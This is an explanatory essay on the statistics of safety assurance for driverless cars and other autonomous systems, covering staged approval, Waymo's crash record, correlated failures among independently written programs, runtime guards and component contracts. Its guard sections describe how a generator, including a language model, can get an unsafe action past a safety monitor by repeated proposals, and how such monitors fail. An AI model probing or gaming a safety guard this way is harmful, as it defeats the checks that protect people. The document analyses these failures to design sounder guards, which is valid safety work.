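Regulators can approve an aircraft type in stages, a process engineers call bootstrapping, instead of approving its whole lifetime on the first day. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, the first year's fleet will fly 100,000 hours, and 10,000 hours of testing and a prior of 95% are enough for that year. A year without failures then supports approval for a longer period with a larger fleet.

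Bishop and colleagues show how quickly a fleet may grow under this rule. With a prior of 92%, past operation supports about five times as much future operation at 95% confidence, so one good year supports the next five if the fleet stays the same size. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. Reaching six times the present total then takes about 2.45 (√6) times as long as reaching the present total did, so one good year supports only another 1.45 years. If a second factory of the same size opens after five years, the supported period falls at once from 7.2 years to 5.8.

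Philip Koopman, an American specialist in driverless car safety, objects to this in a talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022). He argues that it exposes people on public roads to undue risk, whether it relies on miles alone or on a claim that the software is "probably perfect". He criticises the gradual release of software updates for the same reason. The slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), add that testing without a driver is itself unsafe.

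A simple calculation supports his point about miles. In the United States, about one person dies on the roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, a car as safe as the average driver has a 99% chance of covering its first million miles without a death, and a car ten times as deadly still has a 90% chance, so a first million miles without a death hardly distinguishes the two.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that bootstrapping is sound if it starts from justified prior confidence, and say that Koopman accepts this. They concede that the estimated risk is highest for early users, but consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start and operation only reduces it further. This is a good answer for aircraft, whose software has passed years of review. It is weaker for a car on a public road, where pedestrians share the early risk without having chosen it and the prior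 confidence is itself in dispute. Koopman's alternative is to justify each step by the safety case (the structured argument that the car is safe) rather than by the accumulated miles.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Careful safety arguments sometimes turn out to be false. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy it. In Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, the same researchers calculate what this possibility does to the risk of a new system. Suppose an argument shows that the probability of an accident per demand (one occasion on which the system must work, such as a flight) is at most q_L. The argument is correct with probability p_L, and if it is wrong, the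 accident probability is at most q_H. Then:

risk per demand ≤ p_L × q_L + (1 − p_L) × q_H

With a claim of 10⁻⁹, 99% confidence in it and a q_H of 1 in 1,000, the bound is about 10⁻⁵, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of the bound comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. By this calculation, proving an even lower q_L would not make early operation any safer.

A back-up argument can help. It supports a more modest claim that engineers can make with much greater confidence, so that this claim still holds if the main argument fails. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini explain in their slides *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk* (2023) that a back-up argument limits the initial risk but stops helping after a while. The table applies their method to a claim of 1 accident in 100,000 demands that engineers are 80% sure of, with and without a back-up claim of 1 in 1,000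 that nobody doubts.

| Accident-free demands so far | Highest credible risk, main argument only | Highest credible risk, with back-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 5,200 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 54,000 |

After n accident-free demands, the most damaging accident rate to assume is about 1 in n. Once n reaches 1,000, experience has ruled out roughly the same rates as the back-up argument did from the start. From then on, the number of accident-free demands must double to halve the gap between the bound and the claimed risk. Even after 10,000 such demands, the bound is almost twice the claimed risk.

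The back-up is most valuable at the start, when there is no operating experience. It reduces the initial risk by a factor of almost 1,000, although the claim behind it is 100 times weaker than the main one. For a new system, effort may therefore be better spent on a back-up than on proving a main claim that is ten times stronger.

### What driverless miles can show

The largest body of evidence about a learned system in a dangerous job comes from Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. They were involved in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 such crashes instead of 1,026.

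Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than the human benchmark. Three months earlier, after 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) had put this reduction at 94%, which Waymo's dashboard gives as 47 fewer crashes. These figures imply about three crashes where human drivers would have had 50. With three crashes, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is 7.8, or about 16% of the benchmark, so chance cannot explain the difference if the benchmark is fair.

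Waymo's headline comparisons combine deaths with serious injuries. Deaths alone are too rare to compare reliably over 270 million miles, since human drivers would cause only two or three at the national average rate. Even if there had been no deaths in crashes with Waymo's cars, the upper bound from the rule of 3/n would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the human average. Two deaths would raise the bound to 2.3.

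The distance is close to the 275 million miles that RAND, an American research institute, calculated a car would have to drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than the average driver. Showing that it is ten times safer would take about 3 billion miles. Waymo's cars drove roughly 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace they would take 15 years to drive 3 billion.

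Chambers also quotes an objection to such calculations. RAND worked out that 100 test cars would need about 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles it wanted for a precise estimate of the death rate. Derek Jones, another member of the mailing list, replied that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day could do it in 14 years. Strigini answered that this would show whether cars already in mass use had been safe, while RAND had asked whether to permit mass use at all. Both calculations are right. Waymo's record illustrates Strigini's distinction, because its miles are now good evidence about injuries, but nobody had that evidence when its first cars went out without drivers.

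Prior confidence in the cars' safety can reduce the number of test miles needed. According to Bishop and colleagues, 69 million miles without a death would be enough to show parity with human drivers at 95% confidence, if engineers were 90% sure beforehand that the cars were 100 times safer than the target. Waymo has driven almost four times that distance, but such a strong prior is hard to justify.

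All these figures assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. When the software changes, the earlier hours count toward the new version only if someone shows that it is at least as safe as the old one, and a record that spans many versions cannot show this for the latest one. Chambers argues that every changed line of code or network parameter invalidates the earlier hours, and cites a small configuration change in 2019 that took down much of the internet. This goes too far, because the earlier hours still count if the new version is shown to be at least as safe.

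The same problem arises when a system moves to a new place. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much an old record can contribute in a new setting. Its example starts with 80% confidence that the system meets its safety goal and 90% confidence that the new setting is no worse than the old one. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raises confidence in the goal from 84.4% to 89.9%. Further evidence from the old setting adds very little, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the new setting is worse.

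The records also need to distinguish between types of failure. A monitor that determines when a car should brake can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that a log that counts failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

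### Can learned components earn prior confidence?

Prior confidence in conventional software comes from proofs, reviews and an understanding of the design, but almost nobody believes that a large neural network is free of faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) takes the fatal failures of driverless cars as a sign that their failure rate is above zero, and recommends aiming for "safe enough" instead of perfect.

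Bishop and colleagues therefore replace "no faults" with "a failure rate below a very small value". In their example, a decision maker is 80% sure that a car has at most one accident in 100 million km. This person can let the test fleet drive about three times as far as it has already driven safely and be 90% sure of avoiding accidents. The factor of three holds approximately for the first million kilometres or so, because the assumed accident rate adds only 1% to the risk over that distance. With more operation, the assumed rate limits what the method can show. If the prior claim is 1 failure in 1,000 demands, the predicted rate will never fall below that, even after a billion demands without a failure, unless engineers find other evidence for a stronger claim.

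That evidence might come from simulation, laboratory tests and driving on closed circuits. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) concludes that it would have to support "very strong prior beliefs". Experts' opinions are not enough. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do, but an expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates.

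A track record could settle the question, at least for moderate claims. Rushby and colleagues proposed one for aviation software. Researchers would count how many systems that met the standard never showed a failure. For learned components, developers would state a bound on each network's failure rate before release, and independent assessors would later check whether it had held. If the bounds held for 59 networks in a row, the calculation used for failure-free trials would support, at 95% confidence, a prior probability of 95% that the next network's bound is true. The networks would have to come from a comparable process, and 59 slightly retrained versions of one network would be much weaker evidence.

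Each network would also have to run long enough to expose a false bound. Testing a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible. Testing a claim of 1 accident in 100 million km takes 300 million km per network, or almost 18 billion km for all 59. A track record can therefore justify moderate priors within a few years, but justifying extreme ones would require a reason to believe that a development process that works for moderate claims also works for extreme ones.

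Simple guards could justify strong priors sooner. Bishop and colleagues think this is plausible in a factory or a mine, where a guard might only have to detect a fixed obstacle and brake, but not for cars sold to the public.

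## Does a guard work whatever it guards?

Engineers can become confident in a simple guard sooner than in a neural network. The guard's main attraction is that they could then change the network without redoing the safety argument. This fails if the guard tends to make mistakes in the same situations as the network, if the network can make repeated proposals until an unsafe one gets through, or if the guard cannot distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones.

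### Failures that coincide

Suppose a driving network proposes a dangerous action in 1 case in 10,000, and a guard fails in 1 case in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives 1 accident in 100 million cases, but only if the guard is no more likely to fail when the network does. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation simplistic, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret.

The best-known test of independence, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), used 27 ordinary programs that students at two American universities had written separately from one specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran all 27 on the same million inputs. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. If the failures had been independent,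 two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), this happened on 1,255 inputs.

A majority vote among three programs still helped. It failed on roughly 4 inputs in 100,000, about 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 470-fold.

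Algirdas Avižienis, who co-wrote the dependability definitions used here, and his former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that NASA had since analysed 20 programs, developed at four universities by a method close to the critics' own, and had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. They added that programs can fail together without containing the same mistake. Many of the faults that made programs fail together were in unrelated parts of the programs but affected the same inputs.

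*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test. Of these, 27 never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

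Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Changing the model or the language often did not prevent shared failures. Of the pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

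Ron and colleagues consider voting worthwhile anyway, because it reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But much of the gain came from outvoting a single bad program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average before voting would have been 173. The groups of three that failed at all failed on an average of about 416 inputs, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three members share.

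### Why some inputs defeat every version

Statisticians explain these results with a difficulty function, θ(x), the probability that a program chosen at random from all those a team might have written fails on input x. Two teams have two such functions, θ_A and θ_B. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, give the formula for the probability that both programs fail on a random input:

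P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the two failure probabilities. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the other. The table shows how much the covariance can matter when each program fails once in 10,000 inputs and all the failures occur on the same hard inputs.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that each program fails on a hard input | Chance that both fail on a random input |
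|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01% | Certain | 1 in 10,000 |

In the last row, the second program adds nothing. Testing each program separately would give the same results in all four rows, so it cannot show which row applies. The covariance could also be negative if what was hard for one team was easy for the other, but Littlewood and Povyakalo know of no way to claim this with high confidence for a particular system.

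Language models that check one another have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

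### A guard simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply two small numbers without assuming independent failures. It requires a channel so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails however long it runs. If A is the complicated system and B is the simple guard, then:

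P(both fail) ≤ p_A × P(B is not perfect)

A and B can fail together only if B is imperfect, and in that case the formula counts every failure of A as a failure of B too. Whether the guard is perfect doesn't vary from one input to the next. So once both probabilities are known, a flaw in B doesn't make A any more likely to fail on a random input, and the two probabilities can be multiplied. If the network fails once in 10,000 cases and the guard has a 99% chance of being perfect, the bound is 1 in a million.

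In practice, engineers are unsure of both numbers, and these doubts may be connected. For example, a mistaken view of the operating conditions could make both estimates too optimistic. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) considers an engineer who is 95% sure that A fails less than once in 100,000 demands and 95% sure that B has less than a 1% chance of being imperfect. Multiplying the two claims gives 1 in 10 million. But if nothing is known about how the doubts are connected, the bound is about 1 in 20, because both claims might be wrong together, with A always failing and B certainly imperfect.

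The bound improves greatly if the engineer can rule out such extremes. If it is certain that A fails no more than once in 1,000 demands and that B has no more than a 10% chance of being imperfect, the bound falls to at most 1 in 100,000. As with the back-up arguments for new systems, a strong claim that is probably true can be less useful than a modest one that nobody doubts.

Perfection is plausible for a shutdown circuit or a geofence, but hardly for a guard that uses a neural network to find pedestrians. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues therefore extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*. A guard can also cause harm by acting when it should not. Littlewood and Rushby analyse these errors too, for monitored systems of a kind proposed for aircraft.

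### Trying until the guard says yes

Many modern planners keep proposing actions until the guard admits one. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that this can defeat a guard that seems reliable. They use "generator" to mean whatever proposes the actions, such as a neural network or a language model.

In their example, every available action is unsafe. The guard tests each proposal with a separate noisy measurement and wrongly admits 5% of unsafe ones. The probability that at least one of k proposals gets through is:

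1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

This probability is 5% for one try, 40% for 10 and 92% for 50. Repeated tries can happen without an attacker, since retrying after a rejection is a normal way to run a planner.

The calculation assumes that the guard's errors are independent. If they never overlap, the risk is even higher, reaching 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. If a single error, such as a wrong estimate of the gap ahead, affects every test equally, the risk stays at 5% regardless of the number of tries.

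A simple remedy is to limit the number of tries and make each test stricter. With at most 10 tries and a false-admission rate of 0.5% per try, the total risk is at most 5%. This works only if the generator cannot learn which unsafe actions the guard will wrongly admit. Otherwise, it could propose one of those first.

Wan and colleagues propose a more general remedy. Before it considers any proposal, the guard certifies a whole set of actions, and it then admits only proposals from this set. They call an action viable if it keeps the system safe now and leaves the fallback able to take over later. The certified set is sound if every action in it is viable. Their theorem states that, for the worst possible generator:

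P(an action that is not viable gets through) = P(the certified set is not sound)

The proof has two parts. The guard lets an action through only if it is in the certified set, so if an action that is not viable gets through, the set was not sound. Conversely, whenever the set contains an action that is not viable, a generator with full information can choose it. A guard can therefore guarantee a 5% limit for every generator only if its whole set is sound at least 95% of the time, so a 5% error rate for each action is not enough.

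The safety filter in the braking example works this way. At 20 m/s and an estimated gap of 51.3 m, it permits any braking from 3 to 6 m/s², whatever the network proposes. That range is wrong only if the radar's bound or the model of the brakes is wrong.

### The conditions for a guarantee that covers any generator

The theorem concerns a single decision. To extend it to a whole journey or mission, Wan and colleagues need four main conditions:

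- The generator has no way round the guard. If its proposal is outside the certified set, the fallback takes over.
- The guard never relaxes its checks because of unverified information from the generator. A rule that skips the check when the generator reports high confidence would break this condition.
- Engineers have shown in advance that viable actions and the fallback keep the system safe, except with a probability of at most η.
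- The guard's error probabilities hold whatever the generator does. A conformal bound calibrated on one controller's usual behaviour does not meet this condition by itself, because another controller may bring the system into different situations.

If the set fails to be sound with a probability of at most αₜ at step t, then:

P(any safety violation) ≤ Σ αₜ + η

The bound stays the same if someone replaces the generator mid-journey, even with one designed to cause an accident. A bad generator only makes the fallback take over more often.

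The sum grows quickly. A guard that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so even a risk of one in a million per decision adds up to 3.6%. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a different calculation. The guard keeps track of a region of possible states that contains the true state throughout the journey, except with a total probability of at most Γ. It then certifies only actions that are viable in every state in the region. If it does this by an exact calculation instead of a statistical test, the bound becomes:

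P(any safety violation) ≤ Γ + η

The region must contain all parts of the state at once. If a guard estimates 13 quantities separately, each with a 95% interval and independent errors, the chance that all 13 intervals contain the true values is only 51%.

The paper contains no experiments, and engineers must still find the viable actions and justify Γ and η themselves. The delivery robot in the third view, whose guard often failed because its model was incomplete, shows how hard this is. The theorem also covers only a single guard on the only path to the controls, so several guards on separate channels would need a new calculation.

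This bound supports a different claim from Littlewood and Rushby's. If engineers know only that a guard has a 99% chance of being perfect, they can claim a failure risk of 1% per demand for any network. They can reduce this to 1 in a million by counting the network's record of 1 failure in 10,000 cases, but then they have to establish that record again whenever the network changes. A carmaker can therefore retrain its network freely only if the guard alone meets the safety target.

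The guard's success rate can also change when the network improves. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) found cases in a simple simulated vehicle where training the network made its guard less effective. Suppose a network makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a million kilometres and the guard catches 90, which leaves 10 accidents. Retraining removes 80 of the mistakes that the guard caught but adds five that it misses. The network now makes only 25 mistakes, but 15 of them cause accidents.

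### Situations that look alike

Even a perfectly programmed guard cannot act on a difference that its sensors do not show. Suppose an object ahead is either an empty cardboard box, which the car can safely drive over, or a concrete block of the same size. Wan and colleagues prove that any guard faces the following trade-off:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

In this example, α is a limit on how often the guard certifies an unsafe set of actions when the object is a block, and β is a limit on how often it refuses to let the car drive on when the object is a box. δ measures how well the guard's information distinguishes a block from a box. It is the largest difference, over all sets of readings, between a set's probability when the object is a block and its probability when the object is a box. It is 0 if the readings are equally likely in both cases and 1 if they never overlap.

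The proof uses the fact that the guard's decision depends only on its information. If the guard lets the car drive over a block with a probability of at most α, it lets the car drive over a box with a probability of at most α + δ. If α is 1%, the guard must therefore refuse at least 99% of harmless boxes when δ is 0, at least 49% when δ is 0.5, and at least 9% when δ is 0.9.

More measurements help distinguish a box from a block only if they carry information about the difference. If the two look identical to a camera from every angle, a thousand images distinguish them no better than one. Engineers can still make the system safe by keeping blocks off the route, by choosing an action that is safe in both cases, such as changing lanes, or by handing over to the fallback. With such a guard, a better sensor mainly makes the system more useful, because the guard no longer has to treat every box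 as a block.

### Letting the guard use the network's outputs

The neural network that the guard supervises often already has the missing information. Safety standards normally forbid a guard to use it, because the guard could then repeat the network's mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) works out when an exception is justified.

They start from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which the guard finds obstacles by applying geometry to readings from a lidar, a laser distance sensor. The guard is certain to detect any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This determines the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the guard has no information about where the lanes are, so it may brake hard for an object beside the car's path.

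The new design gives the guard the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The guard brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest. Whether the guard may use a particular output depends on how that output relates to the function that the guard checks, which in this case is obstacle detection:

| Relation to obstacle detection | May the guard use it? | Reason |
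|---|---|---|
| Independent: neither feeds into the other | Yes | A mistake in obstacle detection cannot reach the guard this way |
| Upstream: it feeds into obstacle detection | No | One mistake could mislead both the network and the guard |
| Downstream: it uses the detected obstacles | No | It would create a loop that the proof does not cover |

The guarantee holds when obstacle detection fails, as long as lane detection and the sensors work and obstacles are either stationary or vehicles moving away from the car. Bansal and colleagues argue that relying on lane detection is like relying on the brakes, because a car that cannot find its lane is unsafe with or without the guard.

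The new guard carries a higher risk than the old one when both functions fail. Let f₁ and f₂ be the probabilities that a failure of lane detection and a failure of obstacle detection, respectively, lead to an unsafe action. Let f₃ be the probability that a lane mistake misleads the guard. When both functions fail, the probability of an unsafe action is f₁ with the old guard, f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the new one and f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ without a guard. The size of the increase depends on these values, though Bansal and colleagues call it marginal. If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the three probabilities are 20%, 56% and 92%.

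The definition of "independent" also requires only that neither function feeds into the other, so both may use the same camera and lidar. In the experiments, both outputs came from one end-to-end driving network. Low sun or an unusual road surface could affect both, just as hard inputs affected separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The guarantee still holds because it excludes such cases, but the car may encounter them.

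The researchers tested the design in a driving simulator, running each set-up ten times. They made the network miss a parked obstacle by replaying its commands from a run on an empty road.

| Set-up | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle near the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle near the car's lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without a guard | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
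| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Guard that uses lane information | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In a second simulator, the guard also sent the planner the location of the missed obstacle, so that the planner could search for a way around it. The car completed 29 of 39 routes.

These results show that lane information can prevent many needless stops. They are much weaker evidence of safety, because ten runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. Lane detection was also assumed to be correct, so the experiments did not test the case in which the new guard is riskier than the old one.

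### Measuring what a guard adds

The most useful number is the share of the network's dangerous mistakes that the guard misses. Multiplying it by the rate of such mistakes gives the accident rate, without assuming that the guard and the network fail independently. If a guard catches all of 300 independent mistakes, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. If the network makes one dangerous mistake in 10,000 cases, that limit corresponds to an accident rate of about 1 in a million. Engineers cannot use the guard's error rate on ordinary cases instead, because the network's mistakes may be concentrated in the cases that are hardest for the guard.

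Collecting 300 natural mistakes from such a network takes about 3 million cases. Artificial faults are quicker to produce, but they may be easier to catch. For instance, replaying commands from an empty road leaves the guard's view of the scene intact, while fog would affect both the network and the guard. Engineers therefore need to test the guard on natural failures too, and report separately those that occur in bad light, bad weather and other conditions that affect both systems.

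*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a related measure for pairs of language models, the probability that both are wrong when at least one is. Such measures can reveal strong dependence after a moderate number of failures. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that tests can justify modest confidence in independence, but not the extreme confidence needed to claim 1 failure in 100 million.

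The test must also let the generator retry as often as it will in operation, and count unsafe actions per decision instead of per proposal. In Wan and colleagues' example, testing single proposals would measure a 5% risk for a planner that, with 50 tries, gets an unsafe action past the guard 92% of the time. If the safety argument depends on the guard catching a certain share of the network's mistakes, engineers must repeat the test after every retraining.

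A guard that certifies whole sets needs a different test. Engineers should record how often the true state leaves the guard's region, and have a program search the certified sets for actions that cause a violation on the real machine. A single violation would show that the region, the model or the fallback is wrong. They can also run the same tasks with and without the guard to count how many it prevents the system from completing.

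## Does a bound still hold when systems are connected or reused?

Most systems combine many components from different suppliers, and each supplier establishes bounds for its own component under particular conditions. Those bounds may no longer hold when engineers connect the component to others, change it or move it to a different machine.

### Contracts between components

A component contract consists of an assumption, which describes the inputs and surroundings the component needs, and a guarantee, which describes what it delivers when it has them. For example, a radar's contract might guarantee that the measured gap is wrong by at most 3 m, assuming that the vehicle ahead is within 120 m and that it is not raining heavily. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, recommend writing both into a program's code, as a precondition and a postcondition that a computer can check.

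The brake controller can rely on the 3 m bound only while the assumption holds. In heavy rain the error could be 4 m or 40 m, and the contract sets no limit on it. Someone therefore has to show that the assumption holds, either by having another component guarantee it or by having a monitor check it during operation.

When engineers connect components in a chain, each component's guarantee has to imply the next one's assumption. Problems often come from a quantity that neither contract covers. Suppose the radar's readings reach the brake controller 0.2 s late. At 20 m/s the car has moved 4 m closer by then, so the estimated gap can be 7 m too long, even though the radar is accurate to 3 m and the network delivers every message unchanged. The delay reduces the 5 m margin in the braking example to 1 m.

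A new component can replace an old one without further analysis if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A radar that is accurate to 1 m, but only up to 80 m, does not meet this condition. It is better than the old one in city traffic, but at 30 m/s the car needs 90 m to stop, so the radar's accurate range is too short. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) applies the same rule to whole designs. Engineers can reuse a design if the problem it originally solved was at least as demanding as the new one.

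If two components form a loop, each one's assumption may depend on the other's guarantee. Engineers then need a result such as the small-gain theorem to avoid circular reasoning.

### How errors and failures accumulate

Suppose a vehicle in a mine calculates its position by adding ten measured distances, each of which may be wrong by up to 3 m. In the worst case, all the errors are in the same direction and the total error is 30 m. If the engineer combines them as independent errors, the total error is √10 × 3, or about 9.5 m.

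As with the satellite errors in WAAS, the smaller figure depends on how the individual errors are distributed. If they are independent and Gaussian, and each stays within 3 m in 99.7% of cases, the total stays within 9.5 m in 99.7% of cases too. But if they are independent and each is either +3 m or −3 m with equal probability, the total exceeds 9.5 m about a third of the time. A constant error shared by all ten distances is multiplied by ten in the total.

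Some components also amplify the errors they receive. If each step multiplies the incoming error by 1.2 and adds up to 1 m of its own, the error can reach 26 m after ten steps and 187 m after twenty. If each step multiplies it by 0.8 instead, the error never exceeds 5 m, no matter how long the chain is. A contract that gives only the error a component adds therefore isn't enough to calculate the error of the whole chain.

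Failure probabilities also add up. If each of twenty steps fails 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is at most 20%. This limit holds whether or not the failures are independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. The chance is 18.2% if the failures are independent, and only 1% if all the steps fail on the same occasions. Risk accumulates in the same way over repeated attempts to get past a guard.

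Without assumptions about how failures overlap, keeping the total failure rate within 1% requires each step to fail no more than 0.05% of the time. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 6,000 failure-free trials of each step, compared with about 300 for a failure rate of 1%.

### Passing on a claim that may be false

These sums treat each supplier's figure as true, but engineers are rarely certain of it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out what a dependent system may assume when the only information is a claim and a degree of confidence in it. Let y be the claimed limit on the probability of failure on demand, and x the doubt, meaning the probability that the claim is false. The worst case consistent with this information is as follows:

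1. With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and the component fails with probability y, the highest value the claim allows.
2. With probability x the claim is false, and the component fails every time, since nothing rules this out.
3. The probability of failure on the next demand is therefore y(1 − x) + x, which equals x + y − xy.

If an engineer is 99% confident in a claim of 10⁻⁵, x is 0.01 and the result is 0.01001, or about 1 in 100. As before, nearly all of the risk comes from the engineer's 1% doubt about the claim. This is the same formula used for new systems with an uncertain safety argument when nobody can limit the damage if the argument is wrong.

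Ten such components, any of which can cause an accident, have a combined limit of about 1 in 10. Adding the ten claims as if they were certain would give 1 in 10,000.

Bishop and colleagues wanted to test reasoning they had seen in the early 1990s during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The software that shuts down the reactor was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. At one stage, some seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true. By the formula, this requires 99.91% confidence in the 1 in 10,000 claim.

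A review of the whole plant eventually showed that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because engineers could claim higher reliability for a simpler back-up system. The plant's requirement therefore changed to fit what the software could support. Later tests of the software backed the weaker figure with high confidence.

Specialists often have considerable doubt about how reliable a system is. In *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007), 12 experts judged a safety system from its documents. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine, taken together, were about 90% confident that it failed less than once in 100 demands, but their judgements implied an average failure probability of about 1 in 100, the upper limit of that range.

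### How further evidence reduces the penalty

A single success helps a lot, because it rules out a component that always fails. Suppose an engineer is 99% confident that a component fails at most once in 2,000 demands. Before any test, the formula gives a chance of failure of about 1 in 95. After one success, the worst remaining case is a component that fails half the time. That case had a 1% prior probability, a 50% chance of passing the test and a 50% chance of failing next time, which multiply to 0.25%. Adding 0.05% for the claimed 1 in 2,000 gives 0.3%, or about 1 in 330.

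More successes bring the figure close to the claim, but it can fall below the claim only if the engineer has some prior belief that the component has no faults. Bishop and colleagues calculated the effect of both the successes and this prior belief. In every column of the table, the engineer starts with 99% confidence in the claim of 1 in 2,000.

| Demands without failure | No belief in perfection | 50% belief in perfection | 90% belief in perfection |
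|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 95 | 1 in 98 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 12,500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 31,000 |

As with guards, belief in perfection is plausible only for very simple components.

The result applies only to the next demand. Suppose that, before any test, an engineer is 99% confident that a component's probability of failure per demand is at most 10⁻⁵. The chance that it survives 100 demands is then at least 98.9%, because the doubt is about whether the component meets the claim, and that does not change from one demand to the next. An engineer who used a 1 in 100 chance of failure for each demand might instead calculate 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, which is far too pessimistic.

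### Ariane 5: a bound from another rocket

In June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first launch sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996), the official inquiry report, traced the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

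One part of the software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can be at most 32,767. The engineers had found seven variables for which such a conversion could fail. They protected only four, partly because the computer was supposed to use no more than 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

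That was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. The number went out of range, and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any software exception. An identical back-up unit had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data and used to swing the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket then broke apart.

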